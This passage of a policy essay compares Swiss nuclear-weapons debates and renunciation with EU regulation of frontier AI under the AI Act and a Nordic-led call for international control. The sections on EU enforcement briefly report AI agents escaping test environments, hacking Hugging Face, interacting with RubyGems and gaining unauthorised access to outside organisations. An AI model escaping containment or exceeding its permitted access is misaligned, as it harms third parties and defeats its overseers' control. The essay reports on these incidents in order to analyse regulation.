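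The government came out against the ban in 1961. It saw no objection to nuclear weapons in international law, ethics or neutrality, and it valued them as a deterrent. It claimed that their use would not endanger the Swiss population much more than a conventional war would. The upper house of parliament unanimously opposed the ban, and only six members of the lower house supported it.

In the 1962 campaign, the movement had only two national allies, the Swiss Peace Council and the communist Party of Labour. The centre-right parties almost unanimously opposed the ban, and the Officers' Society campaigned hard against it. The Social Democrats recommended a no vote nationally, but their branches in Ticino and the mainly French-speaking cantons recommended a yes. Protestant clergy and scientists spoke on both sides. Supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide and argued that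 the bomb would make a small country a target. Opponents thought a ban was premature because they expected small, "clean" nuclear weapons to become possible soon.

In 1963 much of the argument was about who should decide. The Social Democrats said that letting citizens vote on secondary matters but not on nuclear arms betrayed democracy, and complained that politicians often followed the army uncritically. The government replied that a referendum's "passionate atmosphere" was wrong for such a decision. It also argued that voters would need secret information, and that giving it to them would reveal it to an enemy.

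Supporters of both initiatives had to answer accusations of disloyalty. In 1962 they denied serving communist propaganda and said they were acting out of pacifism. In 1963 opponents accused them of undermining the country's will to defend itself, calling some of them naive idealists and others enemies of the state. The real aim of these enemies, according to a statement printed in the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* four days before the vote, was to weaken Swiss resistance to "world revolution and world domination". The movement campaigned as hard as it could, but the Social Democrats fought half-heartedly for their own proposal, especially in German-speaking Switzerland, and produced no poster.

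| | 1 April 1962 | 26 May 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ban nuclear weapons | Require a popular vote before acquiring them |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| In favour | 34.8% (286,895 votes) | 37.8% (274,061 votes) |
| Cantons in favour | Neuchâtel, Vaud, Geneva, Ticino | The same four and Basel-Stadt |

The 1962 vote split sharply along language lines. The ban won 70.7 per cent in Neuchâtel, 63.7 per cent in Vaud, 60.5 per cent in Geneva and 52.8 per cent in Italian-speaking Ticino. Every German-speaking canton rejected it, and in parts of central Switzerland support was well below 20 per cent. In 1963 the milder proposal won a slightly larger share but fewer votes.

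In both votes, most voters declined to limit the government's freedom to decide on nuclear weapons, the second time seven months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. These results do not show that two-thirds of the Swiss wanted the bomb. Only men could vote, and neither vote was on whether Switzerland should build or buy nuclear weapons. A voter could oppose a Swiss bomb and still think a constitutional ban unwise, or trust parliament to decide.

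### Fighter aircraft and foreign uranium

Planning became more detailed after the votes. In November 1963 a 58-page government study concluded that Switzerland could produce tactical nuclear weapons. The general staff's planners put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years for enriched-uranium weapons, or 2.1 billion over 27 years for plutonium ones. In the spring of 1964 the planners wanted 50 bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each, several times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They also considered underground tests in a part of Switzerland where the army could seal off a radius of two or three kilometres.

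The purchase of aircraft to carry these bombs damaged the programme more than either referendum. In 1961 parliament had agreed to buy 100 French Mirage fighters for 828 million francs. On 24 April 1964 the Federal Council asked for another 576 million. Parliament set up modern Switzerland's first investigative commission, which reported that the government had misled parliament. Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft, several senior defence officials lost their jobs, and Defence Minister Paul Chaudet resigned in 1966.

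On the day the government requested the extra money, Annasohn had applied for 20 million francs to look for uranium in Switzerland and investigate centrifuges, weapon design and testing. In June the Federal Council reduced the work to what one expert in the general staff could do. Stussi-Lauterburg doubts that parliament would have approved a nuclear budget after the affair. Several supporters of mobile defence also lost office because of the affair, and it spoiled hopes that the purchase would lead to nuclear cooperation with France.

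Cost mattered, even though Switzerland could have paid. The original Mirage order with its overrun would have come to about 1.4 billion francs, nearly twice the planners' estimate for uranium weapons. But the planners had an incentive to choose a low figure, and after 1964 parliament had good reason to distrust it.

Switzerland also lacked a steady supply of uranium. The United States had banned uranium exports in 1946, and the Swiss commission had spent much of its early budget looking for another source. The government had bought about 10 tonnes of natural uranium from Belgium, but it needed more. In 1965 Canada withdrew from a contract, and France broke off negotiations because it wanted Switzerland to declare officially that it would use the uranium only for civilian purposes. Switzerland's own deposits turned out to be too poor to mine.

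Swiss industry had meanwhile lost interest in the kind of reactor that a weapons programme needed. In 1964 several large electricity companies withdrew from the Swiss heavy-water reactor project at Lucens and chose a cheaper American design that used ordinary water. By 1966 a government report described a purely Swiss reactor as unfeasible. The Lucens reactor started up in 1968, and a partial meltdown ended its operation in 1969. One cause was corrosion of the metallic uranium fuel, which the designers had chosen partly for military reasons. The weapons option had largely collapsed before the accident.

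How far Switzerland's renunciation counts as restraint depends on what it could have built. It had money, industry and excellent physicists, but in 1965 the defence ministry recognised that it lacked expertise in weapons development. Sweden, by contrast, had its own uranium and a more advanced programme. Switzerland gave up the possibility of eventually building a weapon, which would have required defying the countries that supplied its reactors.

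### A reluctant signature

Switzerland did not belong to the United Nations and took no part in negotiating the NPT, although much of the negotiation happened in Geneva. From 1965 its diplomats learned about the talks mainly from the Swedes. The Foreign Ministry came to see the treaty as a way to ease tension between the superpowers. Energy officials and industry supported it because they feared losing access to uranium and reactor technology.

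The defence ministry wanted to keep the nuclear option and resisted the treaty until late 1967. That year three ministries formed a joint working group, but they took three months to agree on its members, and it met only twice in the next two years. In a memorandum to other governments in November 1967, Switzerland asked the nuclear powers to limit their arms race and promise never to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons. It also said it would join only if enough other states did. By August 1968 a new defence minister, Nello Celio, had said publicly that he hoped Switzerland would accept the treaty. A last committee of opponents, drawn mostly from the Officers' Society and including the chief of the general staff, offered no alternative. Switzerland signed in November 1969, one day before West Germany.

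Even then the government took more than seven years to ratify. In July 1970 it decided to continue exploring uranium enrichment. It abandoned the nuclear option in a 1973 defence policy paper, and in 1976 an official commission stopped looking for Swiss uranium.

Switzerland ratified the treaty on 9 March 1977 with a declaration, recorded in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). Switzerland insisted that the treaty did not restrict energy production, research or future reactors. It reserved the right to approve any change in the definition of the materials under control, and it stated its understanding that inspections would not put Swiss industry at a disadvantage. The declaration does not mention neutrality or humanitarian duty. The government dissolved its last nuclear working groups only in 1988, nineteen years after signing the treaty.

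### Jasper's ambivalent neutral

The traditional explanation, based on security, is that Switzerland became interested in nuclear weapons when Europe was dangerous and lost interest two decades later, when it felt safer. The dates roughly fit, since the government was most openly interested between the Hungarian uprising and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the programme declined as the superpowers began to negotiate.

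Ursula Jasper finds this too simple. She studied the government's public statements from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by campaigners and interest groups, and calls Switzerland an "ambivalent neutral". In her account, changes in Swiss society altered ideas of defence and neutrality until the nuclear option no longer made sense. She argues that the Mirage affair badly damaged trust in the armed forces, previously unquestioned as providers of security, and that more people doubted whether any army could protect them in a nuclear war. She also finds no single decision that began or ended the programme.

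The government's language changed in the way she describes. In 1961 the government played down the danger of nuclear weapons to the Swiss population. In 1963, when it signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests, it warned about fallout and referred to Switzerland's humanitarian tradition, though it added that the treaty left the weapons option open. By 1967 Foreign Minister Willy Spühler was saying that nuclear weapons were too destructive to be useful even in a limited area. He believed neutrality required Switzerland to take part in arms control.

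The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 favours Jasper's account over the security account. If fear of attack was the main motive for wanting the bomb, the invasion should have revived interest in it, but the government signed the NPT the following year. A defender of the security account might answer that NATO's forces shielded Switzerland, and Soviet officials did regard Swiss defence as largely a part of NATO strategy. But NATO was there in 1958 as well, so its protection cannot explain why the government changed course after 1964.

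But public statements are weak evidence of motive. A government that could not buy uranium without renouncing the bomb had a good reason to say that neutrality required renunciation. The budget cut of June 1964 and the supply problems of 1965 had also done much to set back the weapons plans before ministers changed how they spoke about neutrality. Jasper's reading is most convincing on how neutrality could go from being an argument for the bomb to an argument for the treaty. The Mirage affair and the dependence on foreign fuel better explain the timing.

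### What the losing campaigns achieved

The campaigns made the government explain itself. In its 1961 report on the proposed ban, the Federal Council assured the public that it had not decided to acquire nuclear weapons and that no such decision was imminent. The campaigns may also have made secrecy harder to keep. In 1964 Paul Schmid, who was working on the plans, complained that he constantly had to lie about them, and Annasohn supported his request to work openly. That December Helmut Hubacher, a member of parliament, asked the government whether anyone in the defence ministry was working on a Swiss bomb and, if so, who.

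The votes also showed that a bomb would divide the country along language lines. A government that ordered one would have had to impose it on French-speaking Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel, which had voted clearly for a ban. Ministers may have considered this, but the known decisions suggest that money and supplies mattered more. The defeat of the initiatives may have encouraged the planners, whose most detailed work followed within a year. The founding of the anti-nuclear movement in May 1958 may also have helped provoke the government's declaration two months later.

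Unlike the Swedish campaigners, the Swiss movement asked for a permanent limit and needed a majority of the electorate. Campaigners for a referendum on frontier AI would face a similar difficulty, because people who worry about a technology may still hesitate to ban it while other countries are developing it.

### The initiative to join the nuclear ban treaty

The humanitarian argument that lost in 1962 later entered Swiss foreign policy. In 2010 Foreign Minister Micheline Calmy-Rey called nuclear weapons unusable, immoral and illegal. *Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty* (Schepers, 2023) explains that Swiss diplomats then persuaded the NPT's members to express concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. This helped start the process that led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans developing, possessing,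 using or threatening to use them.

Switzerland voted to adopt the nuclear ban treaty but has not joined it. Parliament passed a motion in late 2018 telling the government to sign and ratify, according to the foreign ministry's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. The Federal Council declined in 2018, 2019 and 2024. Switzerland has already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the dispute is mainly about its relations with nuclear-armed states. The government's 2018 report warned that joining would prevent Switzerland from explicitly placing itself under another state's nuclear protection if it were attacked. The neutrality argument has again found unexpected supporters. Some members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party have backed the treaty because it would hinder cooperation with NATO.

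On 23 December 2025 an alliance of campaign groups submitted a popular initiative to make Switzerland join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Le News lists the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Evangelical People's Party and Greenpeace among its supporters. In its press kit, *Medienmappe Einreichung Atomwaffenverbot* (2025), the Group for a Switzerland without an Army (GSoA), another supporter, appeals to Switzerland's humanitarian tradition and its role as official keeper of the Geneva Conventions, much as the campaigners of 1962 appealed to the Red Cross. Swissinfo reported that a November poll of 1,007 people found majority support for joining, but the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a member of the alliance, had commissioned the poll.

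On 1 April 2026, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) that it opposes the initiative, which has 105,674 valid signatures. It called joining the treaty purely symbolic, because no nuclear-armed state or military ally of one has joined, and warned that doing so could harm Swiss security. It offered no counter-proposal and promised parliament a formal report by autumn. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government rejects initiative that champions anti-nuclear weapons treaty*, parliament is expected to take up the initiative in 2027. To pass, it will then need a majority of both voters and cantons.

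## The European Union as a regulatory power

The European Union mostly decides on what terms foreign companies may sell a dangerous technology to its residents, whereas Sweden and Switzerland had to decide whether to build one themselves. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, acknowledged in a July 2026 document that most frontier development happens outside the Union. The EU is therefore a regulatory power, meaning that its influence comes from rules that firms elsewhere follow in order to sell in its market. Its main rules for frontier AI are in the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

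Many European politicians regard this kind of rule-making as part of what the EU is. The EU isn't a nation, but this self-image works much like a national identity.

### Normative power and the Brussels effect

The political scientist Ian Manners gave the idea its academic form in *Normative Power Europe: A Contradiction in Terms?* (2002). Earlier writers had argued over whether Europe could rely on trade and diplomacy or needed its own armed forces. Manners proposed another kind of influence, the ability to shape what other countries regard as normal. He argued that the EU's influence comes mainly from what it is, rather than what it does or says, and traced its ability to shape norms to its origins after two world wars, its mixture of national and shared institutions, and treaties that commit its members to peace, liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights.

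Manners's test case was the death penalty. The EU made abolition a condition of membership and also pressed countries that would never join, including the United States, to abolish the death penalty. The campaign brought Europe no obvious material gain and caused friction with an ally, so he took it as evidence that norms were shaping its policy.

Critics doubted Manners's argument. Adrian Hyde-Price argued in 2006 that member states pursue their shared interests through the EU and leave ethical causes to it when nothing more important is at stake. In 2012, Chad Damro traced the EU's influence to the size of its single market. The death penalty is an easy case for Manners because Europeans give up very little when other countries abolish it. European governments expect frontier AI to affect their economies and security, which makes it a harder case.

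In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that European rules can spread even where people don't share European values. Companies accept EU rules to sell in the EU, then often find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. Once they have paid to comply, they may also lobby their own governments to impose similar rules on their competitors.

Bradford sets five conditions. The market must be so large that firms will not give it up. The regulator needs expertise and the power to punish. It must also want strict rules, because a product that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the weaker ones too. The target must be inelastic, meaning that, like consumers and unlike capital, it cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach. Production must be non-divisible, meaning that a firm cannot cheaply make separate versions for Europe and the rest of the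 world.

Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. The EU has about 450 million residents, most of them prosperous by world standards, and they will not move abroad to use an AI product. But companies can train models almost anywhere, so the EU has much more control over sales than over training. Safety testing is hard to separate by market, since a developer trains one large model for the whole world and a test done for Brussels covers the version sold elsewhere. Companies and governments can, however, easily restrict access by country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. In June 2026 the United States cut off every foreign country from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

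### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act requires every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

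The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if a company used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. If a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops, and that a company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

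Article 55, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), contains the main duties for these models. Companies must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help in causing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

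A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

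Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to correct its practices. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

The EU's AI Act does not cap the size of a model. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties, but a company that meets them may train a model with a hundred times that much compute and sell it. It needs no licence to start training and no approval to release the model. The real limit is the Commission's power to order a dangerous model off the European market.

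It is also hard to tell how much of the work the Act requires would have happened anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities before the Act's duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act adds a legal minimum that a company cannot drop when a competitor gets ahead, and a regulator who can check compliance.

### Models that nobody has sold yet

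The Act works like a product-safety law, so most of its duties depend on a product being put on the market. Its scope provisions, in the Council of the EU's text, exclude research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, which they define as first supplying it in the EU in the course of business. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

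The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The text partly supports this reading. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the FLOP threshold, which can happen before training ends.

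Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects their claim. He says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

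The Act may also cover models used only inside a company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those involving models with systemic risk. On that reading, the Act would cover a developer that ran an unreleased frontier model in its Dublin office, but probably not one that ran the model only in San Francisco, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union.

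The Act covers testing in real-world conditions, but those rules are meant for planned trials, not for accidents such as an AI system escaping from a test and breaking into someone else's computers.

The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. If a European defence ministry trained a frontier model for its armed forces, as an AI counterpart to the Swedish or Swiss bomb plans, the Act would largely not apply.

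| The model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU, wherever the company trained it | Yes |
| In training or testing, for later sale in the EU | The Commission says yes, but lawyers and legislators dispute it |
| In use only inside a company outside the EU | Probably not |
| Trained in the EU but on sale only elsewhere | Probably not |
| Built and used solely for scientific research | No |
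| Part of a system with exclusively military or national security uses | No |

The Commission's position is most plausible for a model that a company later sells in Europe, since officials can then review how the company trained and tested it. It is weakest for a model that never leaves a laboratory in California, where the Commission could ask questions but would have no European sales to restrict. This gap is serious because some of the gravest risks, including loss of control, can arise before anyone sells the model.

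### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The other covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

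The hardest cases come from AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has confirmed that developers of the most advanced models received requests, though she did not name them.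 One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares notes that the Act required a report. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable successors (the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions the meeting briefly).

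A request for information is a preliminary step. It can uncover a breach and may make a company more careful, but it doesn't restrict any model.

The AI Office is also small for the job. The New Indian Express puts its staff at about 125, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts it at 140, including 40 working on AI safety. In July the Commission announced 38 more posts, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again.

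The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Bradford's second condition, a capable regulator with the power to punish, is therefore only partly met. The Commission has the legal power, but it may lack the expertise and political will to use it.

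### Wanting a European frontier

The EU has been loosening some of its AI rules. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)), which amends the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The EU has also shelved proposed rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

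These delays are limited evidence of a retreat from restraining frontier AI, because the Omnibus left the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in place. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. But governments postponed the high-risk rules largely to ease the burden on business, even though those rules protect people in hiring, credit and policing, where one would expect a power that defines itself by human rights to be firmest.

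In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for frontier models themselves and favouring codes of conduct. The French and German governments worried about burdening their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. These developers had allies in government, much as in Sagan's domestic politics model, where groups that stand to gain from a technology press for it inside the state. The Parliament insisted on binding duties and got most of what it wanted.

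The EU is also helping to pay for computing sites that could train the models its law treats as most dangerous. It has set up 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and is planning seven much larger "gigafactories". *Costa* (2026) puts the planned funding for the gigafactories at around €30 billion. When the Commission launched the plan in 2025, it described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run at such a site could pass the Act's systemic-risk threshold in about three days.

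On 12 November 2026 Politico reported on a letter from Finland and Estonia, two of the EU's most digitally advanced members. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, the two governments argue that the EU can still compete at the frontier if it mobilises capital and expands its computing power. They want investment in European frontier models, both for economic reasons and to give Europe influence over the future of AI. As part of the same programme, they call for responsible management, an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents, and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

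The next day the EU's national leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of profound risks to humanity. Mensch told them Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron agreed afterwards that there was no time to lose.

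InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed AI's risks, including its effects on fundamental rights, children, elections, cybersecurity and the concentration of market power. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said that the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards. But the practical results mostly concerned money and timing. Costa called for substantial extra funding, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the cost of "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more and promised a financing proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027. None of these accounts mentions an agreement to limit frontier development.

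So politicians now use European identity to support European frontier AI under European rules. The Act's first article lists its purposes as improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protecting rights and supporting innovation. A company or government that builds a frontier model and tests it carefully is acting in line with those purposes. Even some of the strongest advocates of enforcement want Europe to build its own AI. Benifei has called for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The EU official who worried about offending American firms said Europe could gain more influence over AI safety by developing its own technology.

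This identity could still support a stricter policy. In September von der Leyen proposed talks with the leading laboratories on how to "pace" the technology, after the head of Anthropic called for slower development. She argued that the AI Act put Europe in a position to shape global efforts. But when journalists asked whether the EU needed new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson replied that it already had "everything in place". Swedes used neutrality to argue first for nuclear weapons and later for disarmament. Europe's reputation for responsible rules could change its meaning in a similar way, though European leaders have not yet used it to argue for building less.

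Europe's distance from the frontier also does not count as restraint. Models from Mistral, the EU's leading developer, lag behind American and Chinese ones. The EU has money, researchers and a large market but too little computing power, so it resembles Switzerland in 1964 more than Sweden. If it cancelled the planned AI gigafactories, it would be giving up a capability it hopes to gain.

### What a stricter EU could withhold

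The simplest thing the EU can withhold is access to its market. The Commission could order a dangerous model off sale, and a future law could require a licence before release. The EU could also make permission to sell any model depend on how a company handles all of its models, including those it keeps for itself. That would let the EU regulate much of the testing phase, since a developer that refused to comply would risk its existing European revenue. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares a narrower step in which regulators specify what safeguards they may demand after an incident, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

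An American developer shut out of Europe would lose revenue, but it could still train its next model and sell it everywhere else. Europeans would lose a tool that many of them already rely on. According to von der Leyen, 37 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The threat of exclusion would be more credible if European firms had a good alternative, which is one reason people who want strong rules also want European models. But Europe would first have to add another frontier developer to the race, which is a problem for anyone hoping to slow frontier AI.

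Chip-making machines would give Europe more power over AI training itself. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A buyer that ASML refused would have no other supplier for at least a few years.

An embargo would take effect slowly. Chip factories would keep using the machines they have, though these need ASML's spare parts and engineers. A new machine takes months to install and adjust, and its chips take more months to reach a data centre. The embargo would therefore do little to stop the next few training runs, but it would slow the growth in computing power that later runs depend on.

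The decision would also rest mainly with the Dutch government, because member states issue their own export licences. It has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. It cited national security and was under heavy American pressure. These controls show that a European state can withhold a vital input, but they were part of an American effort to stay ahead of China. Limiting frontier AI in general would mean refusing machines to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well.

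ASML and its allies in government would resist a general European embargo on chip-making machines. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, so the company that controls Europe's strongest means of slowing frontier AI also has a stake in Europe's attempt to catch up. The United States could retaliate too, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. In the 1960s the United States could use its supply of nuclear fuel and technology to discourage Sweden and Switzerland from building a bomb, because both countries depended on foreign suppliers and had little to threaten in return. Under an embargo, the dependent countries would be the ones applying pressure, since EU states rely on the United States for much of their software and most of their nuclear protection.

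## Middle powers and the Nordic call to control frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal for international control of frontier AI. Most of the countries that joined them are middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that cannot individually match the United States or China. Hardly any of them have a developer near the frontier. Like the EU, they are trying to influence companies in other countries, but they have no shared law or regulator to do it with.

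### What Støre and Stubb asked for

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, had explained his reasoning a few days earlier in an interview that appears in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just warned publicly about the speed of AI development, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer. Støre began contacting other leaders. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied within ten minutes that his country would take part, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

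Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, presented the appeal at the United Nations in New York. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

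A developer could meet all these demands and still train whatever model it liked. Testing would take place after training and before deployment, and the new institution would convene governments only after a system had crossed a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* reports that it does not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Signing it therefore imposes no national limit.

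News reports give figures from 20 to 22 for the number of countries that signed at the launch. The official list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland were not on the launch list.

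Most of the countries on the list buy frontier AI from abroad. This position in the market explains who joined better than a shared democratic identity does, since the list includes Gulf monarchies as well as parliamentary democracies. The United Arab Emirates is a partial exception, because it trains its own models and hosts very large data centres.

The call also owed less to public pressure than the Swedish debate of the 1950s did. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Støre launched it in response to concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies. Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about how serious the risks were. Støre may have been right to act on the developers' concerns, but his decision is poor evidence that voters or campaigners influenced him.

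### The nuclear comparison and the American refusal

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which conducts nuclear inspections. Stubb also preferred a body of that kind within the United Nations, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre looked to the G7 and Britain's upcoming G20 presidency, since both groups are smaller and, in his view, more focused. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea of an institution the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

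The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with American and Soviet support. Neither rival wanted many more countries to have the bomb, and the agency mainly inspected other states. An AI agency would have to inspect American and Chinese companies, so it would need permission from the two countries with the most to lose from inspections.

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology director, said that rapid progress was no reason to halt development or restrict it with new global institutions. Støre complained that he had heard Trump say only that beating China mattered. Several American developers were more receptive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions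 alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Company support makes some parts of the call easier to carry out. An American company can invite Norwegian or Singaporean evaluators without waiting for the US government. But it can also withdraw the invitation, and it cannot bind the government to accept inspections.

### The October meeting

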